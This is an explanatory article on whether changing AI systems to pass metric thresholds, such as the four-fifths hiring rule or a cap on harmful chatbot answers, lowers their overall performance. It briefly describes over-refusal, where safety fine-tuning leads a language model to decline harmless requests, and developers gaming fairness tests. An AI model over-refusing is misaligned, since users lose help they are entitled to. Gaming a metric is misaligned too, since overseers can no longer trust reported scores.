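# Does Fixing an AI System to Meet a Metric Threshold Make It Worse Overall?

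## What it means to fix a system to meet a threshold

Laws, legal settlements and company policies often require an AI system to reach a set level on one measure. An employer may need a hiring model that selects women at a rate at least four-fifths of the rate for men. A software company may forbid the release of a chatbot that gives harmful answers to more than one in a hundred test prompts. When a system falls short, its developers change it until it passes. The measure is the *target metric*, the passing level is the *threshold*, and a change developers make to pass is a *compliance fix*.

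People who write these requirements, or who sell systems that must meet them, often assume that a compliance fix has no harmful *off-target effects*. Off-target effects are changes, good or bad, that a fix causes in anything other than the target metric. These effects matter for two kinds of system. A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject, and its errors affect the people it sorts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, and a fix aimed at one kind of answer may change others.

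### A fairness threshold in hiring

The best-known fairness threshold comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, issued guidelines with a "four-fifths rule", which now stands in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). To apply it, an employer first works out each group's selection rate, the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The group's impact ratio is then

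impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", a disproportionate burden on one group. The full paragraph in the guidelines, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints, allows exceptions. A ratio of 0.80 or more can still count as adverse impact if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and a lower ratio may not count if the numbers are small. The ratio is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not the legal test of discrimination, and National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC was planning in July 2026 to rescind the guidelines. Developers have nevertheless treated 0.80 as a threshold to meet.

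Even this simple metric requires a decision about which applicants to include. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) computes the ratio separately for each position because a vendor's algorithm is used in many hiring processes at once. The ratio can be above 0.80 across all of a vendor's clients but far below 0.80 for one job.

Suppose a hiring model screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It selects 300 from A (30%) and 180 from B (18%). The impact ratio is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60. The employer needs a ratio of 0.80 and could reach it in at least three ways.

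| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Total selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 300 | 180 | 480 | 0.60 |
| Select 60 more from B | 300 | 240 | 540 | 0.80 |
| Select 75 fewer from A | 225 | 180 | 405 | 0.80 |
| Rank applicants better, same number of places | 266 | 214 | 480 | 0.80 |

If the employer selects 60 more people from B, those 60 gain a chance at the job, nobody loses one, and the employer has 540 candidates to interview instead of 480. If it selects 75 fewer from A, 75 people lose their chance and nobody in B benefits. Closing a gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off, without helping the other, is called *levelling down*.

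A system can also meet the threshold by ranking applicants more accurately. The old model may have underrated good applicants from B, perhaps because its inputs carried less information about them. A model with better information would lift some of them above the cut-off and drop weaker applicants from A below it. With the total fixed at 480 places, shifting 34 from A to B is enough to pass. Better ranking does not guarantee a pass, because it narrows the gap only to the extent that the model's mistakes caused it. An inspector who sees only the ratio cannot tell which of the three routes was used.

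### A harmful-answer threshold for a language model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they have the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right continuation more likely. A pretrained model will continue almost any kind of text, including instructions for making a poison. In fine-tuning, developers train the same model further, using example answers that people wrote or chose, or scores that reward better answers over worse ones. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. It changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, so a change aimed at dangerous requests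 can also affect answers about chemistry homework.

Suppose a company's policy allows harmful answers to at most 1% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous prompts. Its new model gives 50, or 5%. The developers do more safety fine-tuning until the count falls to 10, and the model passes. The target metric covers only the dangerous prompts, so a model that declined every request would score a perfect zero despite being useless. The metric also doesn't measure the less extreme problem of *over-refusal*, in which a model declines or blocks harmless requests because they look like harmful ones.

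Fairness thresholds also apply to language models, now that people use them to make choices. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested whether language models discriminate when they act, in hiring among other settings, and found an impact ratio below 0.80 in one of thirty-four combinations of model and condition. Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, selected 50.0% of candidates with names that suggest a white man and 64.6% of those with names that suggest a black woman, a ratio of 0.774. A randomization test, which checks how often chance alone would produce such a gap, supported the difference even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The test used twenty-four synthetic profiles rather than a population of applicants, but the four-fifths rule makes no allowance for sampling error, so a developer under a strict 0.80 requirement would still have to change the model.

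### Overall performance

*Overall performance* means how well a system does everything else that its users, and the people it affects, need from it. No single number measures this, and accuracy, the usual choice, can be badly misleading. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app whose makers advertised 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Statistical accuracy is the share of correct predictions, so it gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm.

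The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", using the word in a wider sense. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission explained accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task its makers designed it for, which is close to overall performance. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, developers assessing it have to decide which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the acceptable level, and each decision involves a judgement about whose errors matter. The same melanoma detector might need to beat dermatologists if a hospital means to replace their check-ups with it, but a lower level could be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

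Overall performance is also hard to judge for hiring models, because nobody has an objective measure of a good employee. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes how vendors let clients choose what to predict, such as sales figures, performance reviews or how long people stay. Reviews can reflect a manager's prejudice, and a model trained on a client's existing staff has no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. When a vendor reports that a fix left accuracy intact, the vendor means that the model still predicts the client's chosen measure as well as before, among people who were hired. Readers therefore need to know what was measured before they can interpret a claim about overall performance.

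### The Pareto frontier

Whether fixing a system on one measure must make it worse on another depends partly on how good the system was to begin with. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of systems that developers cannot improve on one measure without making them worse on another. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to study the models that US counties use to value homes for property tax. Each model is a point on a graph, with accuracy along one axis and fairness along the other. A model that is poor on both measures sits inside the frontier, and its developers can move to one that is better on both. Once a model reaches the frontier, making it fairer makes it less accurate. If the two measures do not conflict, the frontier shrinks to a single best model.

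The hiring model with an impact ratio of 0.60 could be either inside or on the frontier for accuracy and impact ratio. If it is inside, its developers can improve one without reducing the other, for example by finding a better way to rank applicants. If it is on the frontier, any increase in the ratio lowers accuracy. The developers can't tell which is true from the failing score alone.

The frontier also depends on the data, money and time available. New information about applicants can make a new model possible, and a tight budget or deadline can rule it out. A frontier for two measures doesn't account for a third. A new hiring model might beat the old one on both accuracy and impact ratio while treating disabled applicants worse, and a chart of those two measures would show only the improvement.

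### Where developers can make the fix

A fix can go in at four places.

- **Data:** developers can add, remove or reweight training examples, as in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), where the fix also cost some accuracy.
- **Training:** they can change what the model learns from the data, by penalising a gap between groups, by withholding certain inputs or, in a language model, by safety fine-tuning.
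- **Outputs:** they can leave the model as it is and change how its scores turn into decisions, for example with a different cut-off.
- **A filter around the model:** they can put a separate program between the model and its users that blocks dangerous requests on the way in or dangerous answers on the way out.

*Bias mitigation* means changing data, training or outputs to reduce differences in how a system treats groups. Raghavan and colleagues found it in commercial use when they examined the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments in April 2019. Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, at least in general terms, and three named the four-fifths rule. Several described building a model, testing it for adverse impact, changing the model or its data if the test found a problem, and then testing again. Two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, removed or gave less weight to inputs that correlated strongly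 with a protected attribute such as race or sex.

Enforcement agencies had used the four-fifths ratio to review decisions an employer had already made. In the loop, developers use it as a target when they optimise a model. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, point out that such tests already have limits when used for review, and that optimising a model against them creates further problems because the tests can distort incentives and developers can game them.

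### Three strengths of the assumption

The belief that a fix does no damage comes in three strengths, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that a fix never harms anything else, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it. Hardly anyone defends this version outright, but it can be an unstated assumption in a model's equations. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator that bars any system below a compliance threshold. A developer spends an amount *b* on compliance, the price of just reaching the threshold is *p*, and having the system on the market is worth *v*. The developer's payoff is *v* − *b* if *b* is at least *p*, and −*b* if it is less. Because *v* stays the same however much the developer changes the system, a fix can make the product more expensive but never less useful.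 For comparison, the paper cites the rule that an N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of airborne particles. A denser filter is harder to breathe through, and the payoff has no term for that.

A more moderate version of the claim is that a fix usually harms nothing that matters. HireVue and pymetrics took this position when they stated that removing the inputs that caused adverse impact could reduce it significantly with little effect on predictive accuracy. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to check because, as Raghavan and colleagues observed, vendors rarely released rigorous validation studies. One harmful fix does not refute a claim about what usually happens. To test it, researchers need to decide in advance which harms matter, then count how often fixes cause them across many systems.

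The weakest version of the claim is that a fix does some harm but more good. Much research on fair machine learning takes this approach. Smith and colleagues describe its standard problem as getting the most accuracy possible subject to a limit on unfairness, which treats some loss of accuracy as expected. Supporting this version requires weighing the harm against the good, which often affect different people, and people may be least likely to agree on how to do that. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even a single exchange rate between missed melanomas and false alarms assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute.

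People with three different views of compliance fixes disagree about these claims. Those who hold that meeting a threshold lowers performance reject the strongest version and doubt the moderate one, though many of them think the loss is acceptable. Their opponents hold that most systems can meet a threshold with little or no loss of performance, so in effect they defend the moderate version. Other critics argue that a system can meet the threshold and still serve people worse, sometimes including those the threshold was meant to protect. In such cases even the weakest version is false. Their simplest example is the hiring model that passes by rejecting 75 more people from group A, without selecting anyone new from group B.

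## The view that meeting a threshold costs performance

Opponents of compliance fixes argue that if a developer already has the best system for a purpose, a requirement that forces a change will usually do harm. *Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) gives a legal version of this argument, using a hypothetical state court that must choose a tool to predict which defendants would endanger the public if released before trial. Option A is fairly accurate overall but more often overstates the risk from black and male defendants. Option B spreads its errors evenly across race and sex but has a slightly higher error rate for everyone. Option C is as accurate as A and as even as B but needs more sensitive personal data. A regulator who looks at one measure at a time can find fault with any of them.

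Bambauer and Zarsky accept that some tools are needlessly biased or inaccurate, and that fixing these need not worsen their performance in other ways. They mention a medical algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Black patients had declined treatment more often, partly for financial reasons, so they looked healthier than white patients who were equally ill. A better stand-in might well have reduced the bias without making anything else worse. Their argument that fixes worsen performance applies to systems already on the Pareto frontier.

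### The best system under a constraint

Let *V*(*s*) be the value of a system *s*, meaning its overall performance expressed as one number, such as profit or crimes prevented. Let *m*(*s*) be its score on the target metric and *t* the threshold. Without a requirement, the developer picks the system with the highest *V* from all those it could build. With one, it has to solve

maximise *V*(*s*) subject to *m*(*s*) ≥ *t*.

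The requirement removes systems that score below *t* from the list and adds none, so the best remaining system cannot be better than the best system on the original list. If the developer's first choice already passes, nothing changes. If it fails and no equally good system passes, value falls. A stricter threshold removes more systems, so the best remaining value can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise.

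The size of the loss depends on the problem. A standard way to find it, which goes back to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the requirement with a price. The developer maximises

*V*(*s*) + λ × (*m*(*s*) − *t*),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a bonus for each unit of the target metric. At λ = 0 the developer ignores the metric. As λ rises, it accepts larger sacrifices of value in return for a better score, and in well-behaved problems there is a level of λ at which its chosen system just passes. At that point λ is also the price of strictness: raising the threshold by a small amount Δ lowers the best achievable value by about λ × Δ. A threshold that the best system already meets has a price of zero.

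### What the hiring fix costs

The hiring model with an impact ratio of 0.60 is an example. Suppose, for simplicity, that the employer hires everyone the model selects, gains 1 unit from a good hire and loses 1 unit from a bad one. Hiring an applicant with a chance *q* of succeeding then gains the employer an average of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, units. This is positive whenever *q* is above 0.50, so the employer does best by hiring everyone above that cut-off. Suppose the model already selects exactly these applicants, 300 from group A and 180 from group B.

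The next 60 applicants from B have chances spread evenly from 0.50 down to 0.40, with an average of 0.45. The employer would lose an average of 0.1 units on each, or 6 units if it hired all 60. The 75 weakest of the selected applicants from A have chances from 0.60 down to 0.50. The employer gains an average of 0.1 units from each, so it would lose 7.5 units by dropping them.

A mixture is cheaper than either. The first people the employer adds from B are almost worth hiring anyway, and the first it drops from A were barely worth hiring, so small changes on both sides cost little. If the employer adds *x* people from B and drops *y* from A, it needs

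(180 + *x*) ÷ (300 − *y*) = 0.80, which simplifies to *x* + 0.8*y* = 60.

The loss is *x*²/600 from the additions and *y*²/750 from the removals. The total is smallest when a further step towards the threshold adds the same loss whether it is made through additions or removals, which happens when *x* and *y* are both about 33. The smallest possible loss is therefore about 3.3 units, a little over half the loss from only adding people from B.

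The same calculation gives the price of other thresholds. The counts are rounded.

| Required ratio | Added from B | Dropped from A | Total cost | Cost of raising the ratio by another 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 19 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 | 33 | 33 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 45 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 53 | 67 | 10.7 | 0.41 |

The last column is the multiplier, scaled to a step of 0.01. The multiplier starts at zero because the employer is nearly indifferent between some applicants on either side of the cut-off, and it rises as the employer runs out of them.

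The employer's cheapest fix works partly by hiring fewer people from group A. At a threshold of 0.80, about 33 people from A lose jobs that they were more likely than not to do well. The employer has no reason to avoid this, since rejecting them and making doubtful hires from B are both costs to it. It would hire about 267 people from A and 213 from B, almost exactly the numbers it would have hired if it had ranked applicants better and kept 480 places, so an inspector could not tell from the full selection counts whether the employer had improved its ranking or made worse hires to meet the threshold.

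The fix that loses the least performance also requires the employer to use two cut-offs, about 0.54 for A and 0.44 for B. If the employer must use the same cut-off for everyone, it may have to give up more performance to reach the same ratio.

### The price of equal treatment in bail decisions

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to courts deciding whom to jail before trial. In the paper's model, detaining a defendant prevents any violent crime they would have committed, but has a cost *c*, measured in crimes prevented. If the defendant's chance of committing a violent crime is *p*, the gain from detention is *p* − *c*. The court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above *c*, whatever their race.

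They then proved that if the court must also detain the same share of each racial group, the best rule still ranks people by risk but uses a separate cut-off for each group. For example, the court might have to detain white defendants with a risk above 0.1 but black defendants only if their risk is above 0.2. Separate cut-offs are also best if the court must equalize false positive rates, meaning the share of people detained among those who would not have committed a violent crime. The cut-offs could be the same by chance, but in practice they rarely will be. Even groups with the same average risk can need different cut-offs, because a group's detention rate is the share of its members above the cut-off.

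Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The county had scored them with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The researchers trained their own model to predict violent reoffending within two years, left race out of its inputs, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants under every rule.

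| Requirement | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

When the number of detainees is fixed, the court releases a higher-risk person for each low-risk person it jails. A single cut-off avoids this, but it would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

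These estimates are the clearest numerical evidence for the view, but they measure the effect of requiring exact equality. A requirement like the four-fifths rule tolerates some difference, so it should reduce performance less. The estimates also assume that the court can only detain or release defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervising risky defendants in the community instead, which would make wrong predictions less harmful, and collecting more data to make fewer of them.

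Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, found that the performance lost by meeting a fairness requirement depends on how closely the information that predicts the outcome also predicts group membership. For example, applicants might be spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, with the good ones to the right of 0. If everyone to the right of 0 belongs to one group and everyone to the left belongs to the other, a perfect classifier selects all of the first group and none of the second. Any move towards equal selection rates then means rejecting good applicants or accepting bad ones. If the border between the groups is at 0.5 instead, some good applicants belong to the second group. A perfect classifier then selects a third of that group, so an employer can have an impact ratio of 0.33 without making any mistakes.

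*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017), an earlier version of their paper, defines the loss as a curve. For each required level of fairness, the curve gives the lowest error that any classifier can reach, minus the lowest error with no requirement. It is zero up to the level of fairness that the most accurate classifier already reaches, and it never falls after that. The paper also proves that the curve is convex for some fairness measures, so each equal increase in required fairness adds at least as much error as the one before. The proof doesn't cover ratios like the one in the four-fifths rule, although the losses in the hiring example happen to follow the same pattern. Because the curve is a property of the prediction problem, a better training method cannot get below it, but better inputs can, since they change the problem.

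### Fairness metrics that conflict

The cost of a fix can also fall on another fairness metric, and in one well-known case simple arithmetic makes this unavoidable. Consider a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend. The *base rate* is the share of a group that will actually reoffend. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the *miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four always satisfy

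false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, only the first term on the right differs, so their false positive rates must differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and a tool with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 0.3 | Base rate 0.5 |
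|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 150 |
| Will not reoffend | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 90 ÷ 700 = 0.13 | 150 ÷ 500 = 0.30 |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the second group as in the first. If a law required equal false positive rates, the developers could lower the second group's rate to 0.13 and keep precision at 0.7, but the tool would then catch only 150 of that group's 500 reoffenders instead of 350. Or they could raise the first group's rate to 0.30 by wrongly flagging 210 people instead of 90. This would be levelling down, because precision in the first group would drop to 0.5 and nobody in the second group would benefit.

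Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally precise for both groups. Both claims were right, and they were compatible because the groups had different base rates of reoffending. In the Broward County data the rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some difference in error rates was unavoidable as long as precision was equal.

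Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are *calibrated* in each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
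- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This is true of any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a tool that nearly satisfies all three must still predict nearly perfectly or be used on groups with nearly equal base rates. The theorem's guarantee weakens as the conditions are relaxed further.

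These results support the view less than they may seem to. They prove that a system cannot pass every fairness test at once, but a fix for one test can still make the system better overall. In the example, a more accurate model might reduce the wrong flags in the second group from 150 to 64 and still catch 350 reoffenders. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 0.13 and a miss rate of 0.3, and nobody would be worse off. Precision would be about 0.85 in the second group and 0.7 in the first, so the tool would fail a test of equal precision. A regulator who also required equal precision would be asking for the impossible, and the only honest response would be to choose between the tests.

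### Resistance to small changes

Accuracy can conflict with safety requirements as well as fairness ones. An attacker can easily make an image classifier confidently mistake one object for another by altering each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. A regulator might reasonably require that a classifier stay accurate under such attacks. The usual fix is *adversarial training*, in which developers repeatedly find the small change to each training example that most increases the model's error, then train the model to classify the altered example correctly.

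*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which this kind of requirement must reduce ordinary accuracy. The classifier has to guess whether a hidden label is +1 or −1 from two kinds of evidence.

One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the other 5%. The remaining *d* inputs are weak. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is tiny. With 10,000 weak inputs, η can be 0.03. A single weak input is almost useless, but the classifier can cancel most of the noise by averaging them all. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

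Now suppose an attacker can shift every input by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each weak input towards the wrong label moves the average of these inputs from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. A classifier that relies on the average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong input is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only that input is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

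Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this choice. If *p* is the reliability of the strong input, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × δ.

With *p* = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. To be that accurate, it has to rely on the weak inputs in the 5% of cases where the strong one is wrong, and an attacker can make the other 95% of cases look just like those. If all of its errors, 1% of all cases, fall within that misleading 5%, it follows the strong input in a fifth of the misleading cases. It therefore also follows the strong input in a fifth of the disguised 95%, which is 19% of all cases.

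If a classifier had to reach 90% accuracy under attack, its ordinary accuracy on this task could be at most about 95.3%. More data would not raise this limit, because the theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities.

Real tasks may differ from the constructed one. Tsipras and colleagues chose a distribution for which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust, but they acknowledged that researchers commonly assume such classifiers exist for standard image datasets, with human vision as an example. In their image experiments, adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. With the full datasets it reduced accuracy, and training against stronger attacks reduced it more.

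Later researchers have questioned how far the theorem explains those losses. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Nakkiran proposed that the loss comes from using too simple a class of models, since a robust classifier may need to be more complex than an ordinary one. This could explain a loss on real images, but not on the constructed task, where the limit applies to every classifier. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the conflict as inherent only under certain data distributions, and cites work in which extra unlabelled data allowed better combinations of accuracy and robustness. The theorem still disproves any general claim that a safety requirement never reduces accuracy, but applying it to a particular product requires showing that the product relies on fragile evidence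 with no more robust substitute. The same caution is needed with language models, whose developers call the loss of general ability from safety fine-tuning the *alignment tax*.

### What the argument needs

The constrained-optimum argument is valid, but its two premises are hard to satisfy. The system must already be at the frontier, and *V* must measure what matters.

Taken literally, the first premise is almost never true. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that calculating the exact frontier requires complete knowledge of the population. Developers have a limited sample, often with less data on some groups, so the model they train falls short of the frontier. The shortfall can also raise one group's error while lowering another's. A defender of the view can reply that a small shortfall hardly matters, and that developers can't use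 room for improvement if they don't know where it is. The argument then depends on the empirical question of how far real systems are from the frontier.

The second premise is easy to overlook because *V* looks neutral. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured crime by arrests, and they warn that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can lead to more arrests of black people than of white people who commit the same crimes. They consider this less of a problem for violent offences. Their measure also leaves out long-term effects and counts every detention as equally harmful, even though jailing a child's only carer does more harm than jailing someone without children.

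An error in *V* can change the sign of the result. In the hiring example, the employer believes that the next 60 applicants from B have chances of success between 0.50 and 0.40. If it has underestimated each applicant's chance by 0.10, perhaps because it trained its model on reviews by prejudiced managers, the true chances run from 0.60 to 0.50, and the employer gains 6 units by hiring these applicants instead of losing 6. It might never discover the mistake from its own records, because they cover only the people it hired.

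## The view that most systems can meet it at little or no cost

Supporters of compliance fixes argue that hardly any system in use is the best available, though they accept that no requirement could improve one that was. A typical developer trains some candidate models on the data it has, picks the one that scores best on a convenient measure, and stops when the result is good enough. It doesn't check whether a different model would work as well and also pass the threshold. A requirement gives developers a reason to look for such a model, which may already have been available.

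Property tax assessment in the US is an example of practice lagging behind the best available methods. County assessors estimate each home's value, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. Smith and colleagues cite repeated findings that statistical models estimate values better than other methods, such as standard tables or hand-picked comparisons. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used such models. The barrier offices mentioned most often was a belief that their current methods worked just as well or better.

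### Equally accurate models

Developers can meet a threshold without making a system worse overall if they can find an equally good system that passes. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that they often can. They use the term *model multiplicity* for cases where several models have practically the same accuracy on a task but work differently or make different predictions.

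Suppose the hiring model with an impact ratio of 0.60 and a second model each classify 85% of the 2,000 applicants correctly. The two can still disagree on 10% of the applicants, or 200 people, if each is right on half of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models select | 233 | 147 |
| Only the first model selects | 67 | 33 |
| Only the second model selects | 33 | 67 |
| Total for the first model | 300 | 180 |
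| Total for the second model | 266 | 214 |

The second model has an impact ratio of 0.80, so the employer can pass by switching to it. Both models select 480 people. If half of the disputed applicants in each cell would do well in the job, both models also give the employer the same number of good hires.

The earlier estimate that this employer would lose at least 3.3 units by passing assumed that its model was already the best possible. If it is, a second model that disagrees with it about 200 people would almost certainly be worse. An accuracy of 85% does not show whether the employer's model is the best possible, because some of the errors may be unavoidable.

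Models can make different predictions because developers gave them different inputs, training examples or random starting values, or chose a different type of model. Black and colleagues proved that models' predictions must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, which would leave developers no alternatives to choose from. They argue that real models are still far from that point and that, for now, making models more accurate can increase their disagreement. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, whose predictions depend more on random choices during training.

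Equally accurate models can differ in fairness, so a developer who compares only accuracy could easily pick the least fair. To avoid this, the developer can build many equally accurate models and choose one with a smaller gap between groups, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), finding the least discriminatory model is hard, but with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one less discriminatory than its first.

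A less discriminatory model can still fail a metric threshold. For example, raising a model's impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.62 still leaves it below a threshold of 0.80. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) focuses on how much a developer can shrink the gap between groups by searching the equally accurate models for a fairer one, instead of picking one without regard to fairness.

On some datasets, models that perform about equally well disagree on many predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models of violent reoffending that performed within 1% of a baseline model on COMPAS data. The models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. No single model would change all of those predictions, so switching from the baseline to another model would have a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Still,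 they show that the choice between similar models matters most to African-American defendants.

Even when switching models does not reduce accuracy for the employer, some applicants lose their places. In the example, 100 people whom the first model would have selected, including 33 from group B, are replaced by 100 others. Black and colleagues point out that the employer cannot use accuracy to justify rejecting any of the 100 who lose out, since an equally accurate model would have chosen them.

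### Filling a fixed number of places

The early field evidence comes from programmes that help a limited number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings. They had built models for government agencies in three of them and designed the fourth around public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which teachers raise money for classroom projects.

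| Setting | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | A person's return to jail within a year | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | A safety violation within a year | 500 | Homes in higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for students in El Salvador | A student's failure to return next year | 10,000 | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
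| Help for DonorsChoose projects | A project's failure to raise its full budget | 1,000 | Schools with more and fewer poor students |

Performance meant precision among the people or projects the model selected. The fairness metric was recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. If a programme reaches 15% of white people in need and 10% of non-white people in need, recall is 50% higher for white people.

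The fix kept each model's scores but gave each group its own cut-off. The researchers ranked the members of each group by score, then divided the fixed number of places among the groups so that recall was equal on one set of past cases. They applied the same division to a later set to check that the fix worked on data not used to design it. They repeated the test over five to ten periods in each setting.

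Before the fix, the gap in recall ranged from 50% in Johnson County to 250% in El Salvador. The fix narrowed it substantially in all four settings and never changed precision by more than one percentage point. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but with so few periods, a significance test could easily miss a small loss. The small size of the changes is therefore better evidence than the test.

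In Johnson County, the researchers also tried a wide range of models and found significant gaps in all of them. Choosing among existing models, as proposed in the multiplicity argument, would not have been enough there.

An example shows why the fix had so little effect on precision. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and each of two groups contains 1,200 people in need. The programme reaches 180 of them in the first group and 120 in the second, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 15% in the first group and 10% in the second. It then moves 60 places from the first group to the second. The people who lose places had the lowest scores of those selected from the first group, and half of them are in need. The people who gain places were just below the second group's cut-off, and 48% of them are in need. The programme now reaches 150 people in need in the first group and about 149 in the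 second. Recall is almost equal, and precision has fallen from 60% to 59.8%.

The total number of places is fixed, so precision falls only to the extent that the people who gain places are less likely to be in need than the people who lose them. Near a high cut-off, this difference can be small. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity also helps because people in need are common on both sides of a high cut-off, so a few swaps can close the gap. If only one in ten people near the cut-off were in need, giving places to 30 more people in need from the second group would take 300 swaps, and the programme would have to go much further down that group's list.

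This explanation is a hypothesis, and the researchers found no loss of precision at any number of places they tried in Johnson County. It could still help explain why Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a clear loss in bail decisions. Their court detained 30% of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador selected about 3% of students each year. The two studies also equalised different measures. The bail study used detention rates, which are compared without accounting for differences in risk between groups, while the other study used recall, which counts only people who turn out to be in need.

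Rodolfa and colleagues tested the fixes in the four settings on historical records, so they did not measure whether the programmes helped anyone. Results for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied much more than those for black people. The researchers expect larger losses where a model's inputs predict need much less accurately for one group than for another.

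### Correcting what the model predicts

Changing the cut-offs leaves the developer's definition of success unchanged. If that definition is wrong, correcting it can narrow a gap and make the system better at its job. One well-documented case is a medical algorithm that Bambauer and Zarsky accept was needlessly biased.

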